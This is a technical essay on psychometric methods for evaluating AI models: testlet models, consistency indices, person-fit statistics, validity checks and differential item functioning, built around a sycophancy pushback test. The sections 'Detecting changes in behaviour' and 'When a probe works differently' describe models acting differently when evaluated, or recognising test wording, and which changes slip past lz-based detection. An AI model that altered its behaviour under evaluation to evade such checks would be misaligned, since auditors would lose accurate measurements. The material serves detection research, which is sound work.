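Mamba looks more vulnerable in the first two rows and less vulnerable in the last. The intervals also get narrower when the prompts are clustered, although we would expect them to widen because clustered prompts provide less evidence. This seems to be because the clustered intervals describe the average over the clusters in the test. Unlike clustered standard errors, they leave out the uncertainty about how the model would do on other kinds of attack, so they are unsuitable for generalising to new scenarios.

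Assuming equal success within a group would also hide differences between templates, which the pushback test is partly meant to find. An assistant that holds its position on four templates and gives way on the fifth would appear to have an 80% chance of holding its position on each. Neither of these studies measures a disposition like steadiness, so an evaluator can't take a typical cluster variance from them when fitting a testlet model to the pushback test.

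### Nuisance or narrower disposition

Suppose an assistant has a large negative cluster effect on a scenario about drug doses. The evaluator can read this in two ways.

One interpretation is that the effect is a nuisance. The five wordings share a fact, a few technical terms and perhaps an awkward phrase, and the assistant happens to be weak on one of these. A different drug question might give a different result. Lin and colleagues describe the usual practice, which is to focus on the general trait and treat the cluster effects as nuisance dimensions that the fitting procedure averages out. *Using JAGS for Bayesian Cognitive Diagnosis Modeling* (2017), a tutorial, likewise suggests that a testlet effect may indicate a dimension of noise. The evaluator then reports only θ, and the cluster effects contribute to its margin of error.

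On the other reading, the assistant does give way more easily on medical questions. This is also a disposition, though a narrower one, and a hospital would care more about it than about θ. Kriegmair and Wulff found that models react to particular content in stable and coherent ways, which gives some reason to expect such dispositions. If this reading is right, the evaluator should report steadiness on medical questions separately, because an average over all topics would hide the difference.

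Model fit can't show whether the answers share a second trait or depend directly on each other. The psychometrician Edward Ip showed in 2010 that a model with several traits can be empirically indistinguishable from a model with one trait and local dependence. In the worked case, the evaluator sees only how often each pattern of answers occurs, such as five holds with probability 0.155. A model with a second trait that takes three values produces that probability, but so does a model with one trait and dependent answers that assigns it to the pattern directly. No amount of data from the same five wordings would favour one model over the other.

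New combinations of questions and wordings can separate the explanations. The pushback test already uses the same five templates in every scenario, so the evaluator can give each assistant an effect for each template as well as each scenario:

log-odds of holding = θ_i − b_j + γ_is + δ_it

Here δ_it is the effect of template t on assistant i. If an assistant is weak on the third template in all eight scenarios, δ captures the weakness, which comes from phrasing. If it is weak on all five templates in one scenario, γ captures the weakness, and phrasing is an unlikely cause. Because the template effects cut across the scenarios, the program can no longer process the clusters one at a time, so MCMC is the practical way to fit this model.

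This doesn't show whether the weakness concerns one fact or a whole topic. To find out, the evaluator needs several scenarios on the same topic that rely on different facts. Suppose the cluster variance on medical scenarios is 1, of which 0.6 comes from a general weakness or strength on medical questions and 0.4 from the particular question. Assistants' effects on two medical scenarios would then correlate at 0.6. If the cluster effects were only a nuisance, the correlation would be zero. A positive correlation might also reflect differences in the assistants' medical knowledge, so the evaluator should compare scenarios on which the assistants were equally confident before the challenge.

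Measuring the narrower disposition takes more scenarios than detecting it. With the same variances and five wordings per scenario, one medical scenario measures steadiness on medical questions with a reliability of only 0.30, even if θ is known. Increasing the number of wordings to 20 raises the reliability to 0.48, while using five wordings for each of four medical scenarios raises it to 0.63. Hardy and colleagues found similarly low values for their benchmark-specific traits. In their bifactor model, the general trait had a typical reliability of 0.85, but four of the six benchmark traits were below 0.30. The other two, instruction-following and mathematics, had the most clearly defined tasks and exceeded 0.60. Their samples contained few questions from each benchmark, so full benchmarks would give higher reliabilities, but a cluster of five paraphrases is even smaller than those samples.

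## Measuring consistency itself as a trait

An assistant that gives way on all 40 probes is as consistent as one that holds firm on all 40. They are at opposite ends of θ, which measures the level of the disposition, but rewording the challenge changes neither one's answer. Lee and Park (2026), in *Measuring and Improving Behavioral Consistency in Large Language Models*, likewise distinguish the two properties because a model can be consistently wrong, or accurate on average but unstable from one run to the next. To report consistency, an evaluator needs a measure that doesn't simply follow the level.

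### Agreement between wordings depends on the level

The obvious measure is how often two wordings of a scenario get the same answer. Suppose an assistant holds on each wording with probability p, and its answers to different wordings are unrelated. Two wordings agree if it holds on both or gives way on both:

agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

Two unrelated answers with the same p agree 82% of the time when p is 0.9 or 0.1, and 50% of the time when p is 0.5. The difference comes entirely from the level of p.

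The evaluator can remove the effect of level by comparing the observed agreement with what unrelated answers at the same rate would give. If answers in a cluster correlate at ρ, the agreement rises by 2ρp(1 − p), so

ρ = (agreement − p² − (1 − p)²) / (2p(1 − p))

This is the same ρ as in the design effect. In the testlet example, two assistants both scored 30 out of 40. The one with six perfect clusters and two complete failures has a ρ of 1, because its results are the same for every wording in a cluster. The one with three or four holds in every cluster has the same result for two wordings in a cluster 55% of the time. Unrelated answers would agree 62.5% of the time, so its ρ is −0.2.

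The correction works badly near the ends of the scale. For an assistant that always holds, ρ is undefined because it is zero divided by zero. For one that gives way twice in 40 probes, ρ is 0.21 if both failures are in the same scenario and −0.05 if they are in different ones, so a single answer decides whether the assistant looks consistent. Plain agreement is still worth reporting beside ρ, because a user who rephrases a question mostly cares whether the answer will change.

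### Published consistency indices for AI models

Most published indices for AI models don't make this correction. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* does correct agreement for chance, but its baseline depends only on the test's format and is one half for yes/no judgements. The correction therefore makes tests with different formats comparable, but not models with different levels.

Lee and Park ran the same decision problems repeatedly. One of their measures is the share of runs that chose the most common action. Another is an entropy score, which is 1 when every run chooses the same action and 0 when the runs spread evenly over all the actions. *RoParQ* (2025) takes the standard deviation of a model's accuracy across three paraphrases of each question, averages it over questions, and reports minus the base-2 logarithm of the result. *Trait and Consistency Evaluation* (Brom, Di Oliveira and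 Weigang, 2026) uses the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of a model's scores divided by their mean.

We can test all of these indices on assistants whose answers to different wordings are unrelated. An index that measured consistency separately from level would give the same value in every column.

| Index | Holds 10% of the time | Holds 50% | Holds 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement between two wordings | 0.82 | 0.50 | 0.82 |
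| Agreement above a fixed baseline of one half (*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*) | 0.64 | 0 | 0.64 |
| Share of the most common answer, over many runs (Lee and Park) | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Entropy score (Lee and Park) | 0.53 | 0 | 0.53 |
| Minus log of the standard deviation, one answer per paraphrase (*RoParQ*) | 2.97 | 1.50 | 2.97 |
| Coefficient of variation, where lower means steadier (Brom and colleagues) | 3.00 | 1.00 | 0.33 |
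| Agreement corrected for the assistant's own rate (ρ) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only ρ passes. The coefficient of variation does worst because it also treats the two ends of the scale differently, making an assistant that usually gives way look nine times as erratic as one that usually holds firm.

Failing this test matters less for repeated runs of a single question, which Lee and Park's two scores were designed for. A model that chooses the same action in 90% of runs is steadier on that question than one that splits evenly. Failing matters more when an evaluator pools different wordings or scenarios, or compares models that lean towards an action to different degrees. Lee and Park's decision flip rate is an example. They had models sort the information in a problem into facts, inferences and emotional signals, and then fed that record back in a second turn. In the newer models, the rate at which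 the chosen action changed fell from 0.385 to 0.069. With two possible actions and independent choices, the same fall would occur if the more common action's share of choices rose from 74% to 96%. Evaluators therefore need to report action rates alongside a flip rate.

Some indices also depend on the number of wordings. *PSF-Med* (2026), a study of medical models that answer questions about images, counts a question as flipped if any paraphrase changes the answer. For the model MedGemma-4B on one set of images, 12.4% of the questions with three paraphrases flipped, though only 4.8% of individual paraphrases changed the answer. If each paraphrase independently had a 4.8% chance of changing the answer, 14% of questions would flip with three paraphrases and 39% with ten. The paper also reports the rate per paraphrase, which stays stable as paraphrases are added but still depends on level.

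Majority voting has a similar problem. *Same Question, Different Answers* reports both a model's average accuracy over paraphrases and the accuracy of its most common answer. If a model answers each of five wordings correctly 70% of the time, the majority is right 84% of the time when the answers are independent and 70% when they always agree, so the gap between the two scores reveals sensitivity to wording here. But at 30% accuracy, the majority of five independent answers is right only 16% of the time. The gap is then negative, so averaging over easy and hard questions can cancel it out.

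The effect of level may also explain part of a pattern in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*. Among models with up to 15 billion parameters, the more accurate ones were less consistent across paraphrases (a correlation of −0.51), while among larger models the more accurate ones were more consistent (0.79). The paper concludes that the larger models generalise better across phrasings. That may be true, but a model that gets 90% of questions right under each of two wordings must get at least 80% right under both, so high accuracy forces high agreement. A weak model can also give consistent answers by always choosing the same letter.

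### What the TraCE-LLM scores measure

The TraCE-LLM study by Brom and colleagues shows how much the choice of index can matter in real data. Five models answered 135 multiple-choice questions in three prompt styles, five times each. The same five models then scored every answer from 0 to 10 for depth of reasoning and originality.

GPT-4.1-nano had by far the highest coefficient of variation on originality, partly because its average was low. The last column below reverses the scale, so that 10 means completely unoriginal.

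| Originality | Mean | Standard deviation | Coefficient of variation | Coefficient on the reversed scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | 4.02 | 2.16 | 0.54 | 0.36 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 6.88 | 1.32 | 0.19 | 0.42 |

Reversing the scale changes which model looks more consistent, even though the answers are the same. The standard deviations still suggest that GPT-4.1-nano is more variable, but by a factor of 1.6 instead of 2.8. They also include real differences between questions, so they don't measure inconsistency alone.

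Brom and colleagues also conclude that depth of reasoning is a much more stable trait than originality. But for four of the five models, all except GPT-4.1-nano, the standard deviations on the two traits differ by no more than 0.12. Grok-3-mini's standard deviation is lower for originality (1.16 against 1.26), but its coefficient of variation is higher because its average originality score is lower. For these four models, most of the apparent difference in stability comes from lower average scores for originality.

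TraCE-LLM also includes an Instability Index. For each model and prompt style, it takes five numbers: an accuracy score, and the mean and variance of each trait. It reduces these to two dimensions and averages the distances between the model's three prompt styles. Three of the five numbers measure levels rather than spread, so a model can get a high index either because its average changes with the prompt or because its answers become more scattered. Grok-3-mini had the highest index, 1.09, about twice that of GPT-4.1-nano, and Brom and colleagues attribute this to Grok giving up originality to stay correct. This shift is a kind of inconsistency, but some of it may be appropriate, since only two of the three prompts ask for step-by-step reasoning.

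### A separate discrimination for each respondent

Even ρ rises when a scenario is hard for every assistant, but IRT can allow for difficulty. The psychometrician James Lumsden proposed giving a discrimination to each respondent instead of each probe:

P(hold) = 1 / (1 + exp(−c_i(θ_i − b_j)))

Here c_i measures how closely assistant i's answers follow the difficulty of the probes. The person response curve shows how the assistant's probability of holding falls as difficulty increases. The curve crosses one half at difficulty θ_i, and c_i determines how steeply it falls.

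| Difficulty b | Assistant with θ = 1, c = 1 | Assistant with θ = 0.5, c = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| 0 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0.27 | 0.05 |

If every probe had a difficulty of 0, these assistants would be indistinguishable. The evaluator therefore needs probes with a wide range of difficulties, and enough other respondents to estimate those difficulties. Each assistant also has to answer many probes. With 40 locally independent probes whose difficulties are spread evenly from −2 to 2, an assistant in the middle of the range with c = 1 has a standard error of about 0.35 for c, so an assistant with c = 1.5 would be hard to tell from an average one.

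*Reliability and External Validity of Personality Test Scores* (Ferrando and Navarro-González, 2021) traces how the idea developed. In 1978 Lumsden assumed that items were perfect and that all error came from people. This implies that every item on a personality test discriminates equally and that longer tests are no more reliable, and neither is true. His 1980 version gave every item the same amount of error. Pere Ferrando took up person reliability in a 2004 paper on personality tests, and later models let the amount of error vary across both people and items. *An IRT Modeling Approach for Assessing Item and Person Discrimination* (2016) does this for yes/no answers.

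In the version that Ferrando and Navarro-González use, a respondent's level fluctuates around θ from one item to the next, with a variance σ_i² that is larger for less consistent people. For a test of n items, in units where θ has a variance of 1,

reliability = 1 / (1 + (average σ_i² + average item variance) / n)

If σ_i² averages 1, no single item can have a reliability above 0.5, however well the evaluator writes it. The formula also implies that the same test will be less reliable in a group of more erratic respondents. But the formula assumes that fluctuations are independent across items, and five wordings of one scenario probably share most of their fluctuation.

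Short tests are a problem for these models. Ferrando notes that a questionnaire with several scales may have too few items in each for stable estimates, and proposes a model that analyses the scales together. In *Person Fit and Person Reliability*, Bell estimated person response curves for 350 Australian school students on 40 reading questions, but had to drop 31 students, mostly because a nearly flat curve gives an implausibly extreme value of θ.

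A low c means that the assistant's successes and failures don't follow the order of difficulty that other assistants share. Its behaviour isn't necessarily erratic, because an assistant with unusual gaps in its knowledge could give the same answer to all five wordings of every scenario and still have a low c.

### A separate variance for each respondent

The testlet model deals with such gaps through the cluster effect γ, but it assumes that cluster effects are equally variable for every assistant. A location-scale model drops that assumption. It gives each assistant a location, θ, and a scale, the standard deviation σ_i of its own cluster effects:

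γ_is is normal with mean 0 and variance σ_i²

log σ_i = μ + u_i

μ sets the typical scale, and u_i is how far assistant i departs from it. The logarithm keeps σ_i positive. If the model treats u_i as a random draw from a common distribution, it pulls poorly measured assistants towards the average.

A large σ_i means that an assistant is inconsistent across situations, but also that rewording a question rarely changes its answer. For example, two assistants might both have θ = 0 and face probes with b = 0 and a = 1. The first has no cluster effects, so it holds half the time on every wording. The second has a cluster effect of 3 on half of the scenarios and −3 on the rest, so it holds 95% of the time in some and 5% in others. Both hold on half the probes overall, but two wordings of a scenario agree 50% of the time for the first assistant and 91% for the second. An evaluator who wants to measure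 sensitivity to phrasing should give each assistant a separate variance for its reactions to templates.

If the evaluator ignores the clusters in the same example, the person response curve of the assistant with large cluster effects looks almost flat, with a c of about 0.27. Averaged over scenarios, the assistant holds on 63% of probes with b = −2 and 37% of those with b = 2, even though its answers within each scenario depend on difficulty in the normal way.

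To estimate σ_i, the evaluator needs many scenarios for each assistant. The previous section's approximation for the error of a cluster variance also applies here, with the number of scenarios replacing the number of assistants. For a true variance of 1 and five wordings per scenario, the standard error is about 1.0 with eight scenarios, 0.4 with 50 and 0.2 with 200. Running every probe 20 times would lower the error with eight scenarios only to about 0.5. The pushback test is therefore too small to measure individual differences in σ_i, but a benchmark with hundreds of scenarios might be large enough.

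### Does the trait apply equally to everyone?

The psychologist Auke Tellegen examined consistency in personality assessment in a 1988 article. One issue in this literature is whether a trait applies to everyone to the same degree. Psychologists call this degree traitedness. Someone may be talkative in some settings and silent in others, so a moderate extraversion score describes them poorly. The AI equivalent would be an assistant whose response to pushback depends so much on the topic that its overall steadiness predicts little.

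Researchers have tried several measures of traitedness. Tice (1989), in *Metatraits*, discussed the variance between a person's answers to different items. This variance also depends on the person's level. On a scale from 1 to 5, the standard deviation can reach 2 for a person who averages 3, but only 0.87 for one who averages 4.8. LaHuis, Barnes and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring Traitedness With Person Reliability Parameters*, used models in which a person's level changes from item to item. They found some evidence in two sets of personality data that the models' person reliability parameters reflect traitedness. Reise and Waller (1993), in *Traitedness and the Assessment of Response Pattern Scalability*, used a person-fit statistic that most later work calls lz.

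### The person-fit statistic lz

Person fit is how well one respondent's answers agree with the fitted model's predictions. The calculation of lz starts from the logarithm of the probability of the respondent's answers. With y as the answer to a probe (1 or 0) and P as the predicted probability of holding,

L = sum of [y × log P + (1 − y) × log(1 − P)]

The model also implies an average and a variance for L:

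E = sum of [P × log P + (1 − P) × log(1 − P)]

V = sum of P(1 − P) × [log(P / (1 − P))]²

lz = (L − E) / √V

Suppose an assistant has probabilities of 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2 of holding on four probes. Then E is −2.11 and V is 0.93.

| Answers | Probability | L | lz |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1100 | 0.302 | −1.20 | 0.95 |
| 0101 | 0.0084 | −4.78 | −2.77 |

The patterns 1100 and 0101 both have two holds. We would expect 1100, because its holds are on the two easy probes. The pattern 0101 fails the easiest probe and holds on the hardest, which makes it 36 times less likely than 1100. A strongly negative lz indicates a surprising pattern, and a high lz indicates an orderly one.

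Subtracting E and dividing by √V removes much of the effect of level, but lz is informative only when probes differ in difficulty. If all 40 pushback probes are equally hard, an assistant that holds on 30 has a fitted probability of 0.75 on every probe. Its lz is then exactly 0, whether its ten failures are in two scenarios or spread over eight. Ferrando extends lz to people who take the same test twice within a short interval, which would suit an evaluator who runs every probe twice.

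In practice, person fit and a respondent's own discrimination carry much of the same information. Bell found a correlation of −0.84 between the slope of a student's response curve and a Rasch misfit index, so students with flatter curves tended to fit the model worse.

Reise and Waller's results are a reason to be cautious about treating lz as a trait. They calculated it for 1,000 people on 11 personality scales, and on each scale the values from two halves of the items agreed poorly. They still thought the index could be useful if applied judiciously. AI evaluators can ask far more questions than a personality questionnaire contains, which should make lz more reliable. They should still check that lz from one half of the scenarios predicts lz from the other half before calling a model inconsistent.

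### How local dependence distorts lz

The formula for V adds up the variances of the probes as if the answers were independent given θ. When wordings of a scenario succeed or fail together, L varies more than V implies. If a scenario's five wordings are equally hard and their answers correlate at 0.25 given θ, the true variance of L is twice V, by the same formula as the design effect. The standard deviation of lz is then about 1.4 instead of 1, and a cut-off of −1.64 flags about 12% of ordinary assistants instead of the intended 5%. If the five wordings are effectively copies, it flags about 23%.

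Many of these false alarms would be assistants that fail all five wordings of an easy scenario because they don't know a particular fact. The remedy is to use a testlet model to calculate the probability of each cluster's whole pattern of answers, averaging over γ, and to build the statistic from the eight cluster patterns instead of the 40 individual answers. Lin and colleagues derive person-fit statistics for the Rasch testlet model.

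Another option is to set the cut-off from real respondents. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues did this for 171 models on HarmBench and flagged the lowest 10%, which gave a cut-off of −0.87. A normal distribution would put it at −1.28, which would have flagged fewer genuine models than intended. An empirical cut-off keeps the overall false-alarm rate at the chosen level, but too many of the false alarms will still come from models with large cluster effects.

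### Detecting changes in behaviour

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used lz to look for models that behave differently under evaluation. They prompted models to be cautious on every request, only in the harm category where the model was weakest, or only on requests with a trigger phrase.

| Where the model became more cautious | Runs flagged, at a 10% false-positive rate |
|---|---|
| Its weakest category | 90% |
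| Requests with a trigger phrase | 97% |
| Every request | 35% |

The figures are approximate because each comes from about 30 runs. The 35% also combines three prompts with very different results. The prompt that offered the model an incentive had 70% of its runs flagged, and the other two had about 20%.

As Fonseca Rivera and colleagues explain, a model that changes uniformly looks like a normal model with a different ability. Because the probability of each answer depends on θ − b, raising the chance of refusal on every request in the right proportion is the same as raising θ. In the four-probe example, adding 1.69 to θ (the median change in the study) with a = 1 raises the probabilities from 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2 to 0.98, 0.93, 0.78 and 0.58. An assistant that was steadier to begin with would have the same probabilities, so someone who sees only the new answers will estimate a higher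 θ and find that the pattern fits well. A selective change moves θ by only 0.24 to 0.35 in the study, so the new refusals on hard requests remain surprising.

Detecting a uniform change requires an earlier measurement. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues compared θ from a 40-item test with the model's previous estimate, they flagged 84% of the uniform runs. Using both this comparison and lz, they flagged 94% to 97% of each kind of run, though an auditor who acts on either test should expect more false alarms than from lz alone. They tested only models that followed a prompt, and a model trained to evade detection might be harder to catch.

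Correcting lz for local dependence could make selective changes harder to detect. A model that becomes cautious in only one harm category has, in effect, a large γ for that category. A testlet model with harm categories as clusters will attribute some of that change to ordinary variation between categories. Leaving out the cluster effects keeps the test sensitive to such changes, but also flags honest models with unusual strengths or weaknesses. To distinguish the two cases, the auditor can compare a model's cluster effects with its earlier ones, or with those from prompts that give no sign of an evaluation. A long-standing weakness should appear in both sets of results.

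## Checking whether the score predicts behaviour

A testlet model can fit the 40 pushback answers very well even if its θ barely measures steadiness. A system could also score high because it knows the eight facts well, never changes an answer for any reason, or recognises a sycophancy test and has learned how to pass it.

To find out which trait θ measures, the evaluator has to compare it with something outside the test. Psychometricians usually check first that the score agrees with other measures of the same disposition (convergent validity), then that it does not agree with measures of different dispositions (discriminant validity), and finally that it predicts behaviour on new tasks (predictive validity).

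### A table of traits and methods

In 1959 Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske combined the first two checks in what they called a multitrait-multimethod matrix. The evaluator measures at least two traits by at least two methods and correlates every score with every other.

In the running example, the second trait could be willingness to update on good evidence. The two methods could be a chat test, like the pushback test, and a questionnaire in which models describe themselves. The correlations below are invented, and the numbers in brackets are reliabilities.

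| | Steadiness, chat | Updating, chat | Steadiness, questionnaire | Updating, questionnaire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steadiness, chat | (0.83) | | | |
| Updating, chat | −0.20 | (0.80) | | |
| Steadiness, questionnaire | 0.15 | 0.05 | (0.93) | |
| Updating, questionnaire | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.65 | (0.93) |

The two measures of steadiness correlate at only 0.15, and the two measures of updating at 0.20. These correlations should be among the highest in the table, but the highest is 0.65, between two different traits on the same questionnaire. So although the questionnaire scores are highly reliable, they mostly reflect effects of the method, such as response bias or a habit of describing oneself as a good assistant.

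The −0.20 is a good result for the chat test. If it were −0.75, "steadiness" would mostly mean refusing to change any answer, as with the models that Shapira and colleagues prompted to be less sycophantic.

A poor result for the questionnaire doesn't show that the chat test is valid. To show that, the evaluator needs a second measure of what assistants do, such as a coding task in which the user doubts a correct bug diagnosis without giving a reason. If this measure has a reliability of 0.80, its expected correlation with the pushback test is at most √(0.83 × 0.80), or 0.81, even if both measure the same trait. An observed correlation of 0.57 would then correspond to a correlation of 0.70 between the traits.

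The second measure has to match the definition of the disposition. Huang and Zhang's two kinds of pushback produced almost unrelated rankings of models on moral questions, so a test that uses opposing opinions might give different results from the running example only because it measures something else.

### New scenarios and new tasks

Predictive checks are easy to pass by accident if the new test reuses old material. Suppose that in the earlier reliability example general steadiness doesn't exist, so its variance is 0 instead of 1. What remains is 1/8 from the scenarios and 3/40 from the probes. If the evaluator writes five fresh wordings for the same eight scenarios, the old and new scores correlate at

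(1/8) / (1/8 + 3/40) = 0.63

The correlation of 0.63 comes entirely from the assistants' reactions to eight particular questions, so it doesn't show that the score predicts behaviour. With eight new scenarios, the correlation would be zero.

The easiest version of this check uses new scenarios in the same chat format, and a harder one uses a different kind of task, such as the disputed bug. The evaluator should also compare θ with simpler predictors, such as the plain percentage of holds and the model's accuracy before the challenge. If accuracy predicts behaviour on the bug task just as well, the pushback test hasn't improved the prediction.

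Few evaluators have enough models to estimate precisely how well the score predicts behaviour. With 25 independent models, an observed correlation of 0.5 between score and behaviour has a 95% interval from about 0.13 to 0.75.

### When a probe works differently for two groups

A score can also mislead because some probes are easier for one group of models than for models in another group with the same θ. This is called differential item functioning (DIF).

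Suppose the third of the five templates copies its challenge from a public sycophancy benchmark. Newer models may have seen that benchmark in training and recognise the wording as a test. For older models, a probe with this template has a difficulty of 0.5. For newer models its difficulty is −0.5. With a discrimination of 1, the chances of holding are:

| θ | Older models hold | Newer models hold |
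|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.18 | 0.38 |
| 0 | 0.38 | 0.62 |
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.82 |

At every level of the trait, the newer models' odds of holding are 2.7 times those of the older models. The comparison has to be made at equal θ because a difference in overall rates could reflect a real difference in steadiness. If the newer models average θ = 1 and the older ones θ = 0, the newer models hold 82% of the time on this probe and the older ones 38%. Of that 44-point gap, 24 points come from the difference in steadiness and 20 from the familiar wording.

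Recognition can produce this effect because some wordings look more like a test than others. Evidence that models react to such cues comes from questionnaires. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) describes earlier work by Salecha and colleagues in which models gave more socially desirable answers as they saw more items, shifting by up to 1.2 standard deviations. The shift was larger in more capable models, and the proposed explanation is that the models detect that they are being evaluated.

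The evaluator has to estimate θ without the suspect probes. If eight of the 40 probes are one unit easier for the newer models, including them raises those models' estimated θ by about 0.2. The eight probes then look only 0.8 easier, and the other 32 look 0.2 harder even though their difficulty hasn't changed.

If newer models recognise the whole test, all 40 probes become easier together, much as with the caution prompts that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues applied to every request. The newer models' θ then rises by a full unit but no probe shows DIF, so DIF analysis can't rule out recognition. To check for recognition, the evaluator needs some challenges that don't resemble a test, such as a doubtful remark midway through a long editing job.

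DIF also has more ordinary causes. If all five wordings of one scenario favour the newer models, those models probably know the fact better. Recognition is more plausible if the third template favours them in all eight scenarios.

Small samples make single probes hard to judge. With 25 independent models in each group, the difference between two estimated difficulties has a standard error of at least 0.57, so a test would often miss a true difference of 1. Averaging over the eight probes that share the template could reduce the standard error to about 0.2 at best.

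### What models say about themselves and what they do

Researchers have applied these checks mostly to questionnaires. A personality questionnaire may fail to predict a model's behaviour because it covers human traits. To test this explanation, Contreras wrote 300 items about things language models do, such as adding disclaimers or declining ambiguous requests. For 240 items, the model indicated how far it agreed with a statement, and for the other 60 it chose a response to a described situation. Each of 25 models from 17 developers answered every item 30 times, each time in a fresh conversation.

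A factor analysis of the 240 statements gave five traits, covered by 100 of them. The traits were excellent by the usual internal standards. Cronbach's alpha was at least 0.93 for each, and the structure was nearly identical in two halves of the runs.

For the behavioural side, Contreras wrote 20 ordinary user requests and collected five replies to each from every model, 2,500 in all. A panel of three AI judges rated all of them on the five traits, and 151 people rated a sample of 300. These are the correlations across the 25 models:

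| Trait | Self-report and human ratings | AI judges and human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness (adapts and engages) | 0.18 | 0.59 |
| Deference (stays in scope, withholds judgement) | −0.10 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness (cautious, refuses ambiguous requests) | −0.14 | 0.63 |
| Boldness (original, opinionated) | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity (preambles, disclaimers, offers) | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| Average | 0.09 | 0.51 |

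Guardedness is the most informative example, because people and AI judges largely agreed about which models were cautious, but the models' self-descriptions did not match those ratings. Llama 4 Maverick described itself as slightly less guarded than average, but people rated it almost two standard deviations more guarded. Claude Opus 4.6 rated itself two standard deviations below average, while people rated it slightly above.

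Verbosity is an apparent exception, but its correlation of 0.40 is uncertain, with an interval from −0.18 to 0.70. Self-reported verbosity also correlated only 0.12 with the number of words a model wrote.

People rated 300 replies, only 12 per model, and the reliability of their scores was between 0.31 and 0.62. Such low reliability limits how high the correlations could go, but after correcting for it, four of the five are still between −0.18 and 0.26. The interval for the average correlation, from −0.07 to 0.18, rules out a moderate link overall, but not for every trait, since the interval for responsiveness reaches 0.46.

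The questionnaire also failed a convergent check between two of its own formats. Statements and described situations about the same tendencies ranked the models in unrelated ways, with an average correlation of −0.07. The gap therefore exists within the questionnaire as well as between the questionnaire and conversation.

AI judges may make self-reports look more valid than they are. For responsiveness, the models' self-descriptions correlated 0.53 with the judges' ratings but only 0.18 with people's ratings. The difference is only just significant (p = 0.04), and Contreras did not correct for testing several traits, so it needs replication. It is still a good reason to include human ratings in a convergent check when language models produce both the self-reports and the judgements.

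An earlier study, *The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025), used human traits and more formal tasks. It gave 12 instruction-tuned models a Big Five personality inventory, a self-regulation questionnaire, and tasks on risk-taking, social bias, honesty and sycophancy. In the sycophancy task, a model answered a moral dilemma and then saw it again with a user's conflicting opinion. About 24% of the associations between traits and tasks were statistically significant. Of those, 52% ran in the direction that psychologists find in people, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

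These figures show that findings about people don't carry over to models. They are weaker evidence that self-reports contain no information, because an association in the opposite direction to the human one could still help to predict behaviour. Among individual models, only Qwen3-235B was clearly above chance, with 82% of its associations in the human direction. Han and colleagues fitted each model separately, so the differences in self-report came from changes in the system prompt, the temperature and chance. With so little real variation in the trait, even a valid questionnaire might predict nothing.

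A second experiment in the study avoids this problem by changing the trait deliberately. Prompting models to be agreeable strongly raised their self-reported agreeableness under all three prompting methods, but the effect on sycophancy was weak and inconsistent.

Questionnaire results also correlate far more with each other than with what models are likely to write. Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, ranked ten values within each of eight open models. Rankings from two versions of a values questionnaire had an average correlation of 0.74. To measure behaviour, the researchers calculated the probability each model assigned to prepared replies to real user queries. Earlier work with human raters had linked each reply to certain values. The rankings from these probabilities had a correlation of only about 0.3 with those from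 the questionnaires.

When people took the same questionnaires, their scores did predict which of the prepared replies they identified with, which suggests that the low figure doesn't arise because the replies are unrelated to the questionnaires. Song and colleagues think the wording of the items partly explains the low figure, because it makes the value or trait being measured obvious. When they rewrote the items to hide that value or trait, the models' answers became less consistent.

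Questionnaires do badly on discriminant checks too. In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026) gave 50 models 45 questionnaires on subjects as different as empathy, mindfulness and the need for certainty. A single component accounted for 47.1% of the variation in the questionnaire scores. Models at one end of this component agreed more with statements about feelings and bodily sensations, and less with socially desirable ones. A model's score for "empathy" may therefore largely reflect whether it attributes experiences to itself.

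### Choosing an action

One response to these failures is to ask models what to do in a situation instead of what they are like. Employers use tests of this kind, called situational judgment tests, to select staff. Yost, Jain and colleagues wrote one about police work in *Measure what Matters* (2025). Each scenario offers six reasonable actions, each representing one of six personality traits. Language models answered the test while playing fictional police officers.

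Since every option belongs to a different trait, the authors used a multidimensional IRT model, which gives each respondent several traits at once:

P(persona p chooses option k in scenario j) = exp(c_jk + a_j θ_pk) / sum of the same expression over all six options

Here θ_pk is the persona's level on the trait that option k represents, c_jk is the option's general appeal, and a_j is the scenario's discrimination. If all six options are equally appealing, a persona with average traits chooses each with probability 1/6, or 0.17. With a discrimination of 1.6, about the average in the study, a persona one standard deviation above average on agreeableness chooses the agreeable option with probability 0.50.

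Yost and colleagues report that a higher θ significantly predicted the choice of the matching option for five of the six traits, but they had estimated θ from those same choices, so this is not a predictive check. Their comparison with outside benchmarks is better evidence. Across 500 personas, the share of agreeable choices had a rank correlation of 0.70 with scores on EmoBench, a test of emotional understanding, compared with 0.51 for self-reported agreeableness. The share of extraverted choices had a correlation of −0.79 with truthfulness on TruthfulQA.

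These correlations are not all separate findings. A persona's six shares must add up to 100%, so more choices of one kind mean fewer of another. Conscientious choices averaged 56% of the total, and their share correlated at −0.86 with the share of agreeable choices. The negative correlation between conscientiousness and EmoBench scores (−0.63) therefore largely repeats the agreeableness result.

The correlations show that a persona prompt which changes a model's choices in police scenarios also changes its benchmark answers. This is prediction across tasks, which is more than Han and colleagues achieved with their persona prompts. A further limit is that the respondents were personas, so the result may not extend to differences between models.

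### One safety trait or several

Comparisons between behavioural tests avoid self-report altogether. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues estimated a separate θ for each of eight safety benchmarks and then analysed the correlations between them, using the 134 models with complete scores. One factor explained 47% of the variation, two explained 69% and three explained 77%. They chose three:

| Factor | Benchmarks | How they score replies |
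|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, AHB and, in reverse, OR-Bench-Hard | Language model as judge |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA, Do-Not-Answer | Other trained scorers |
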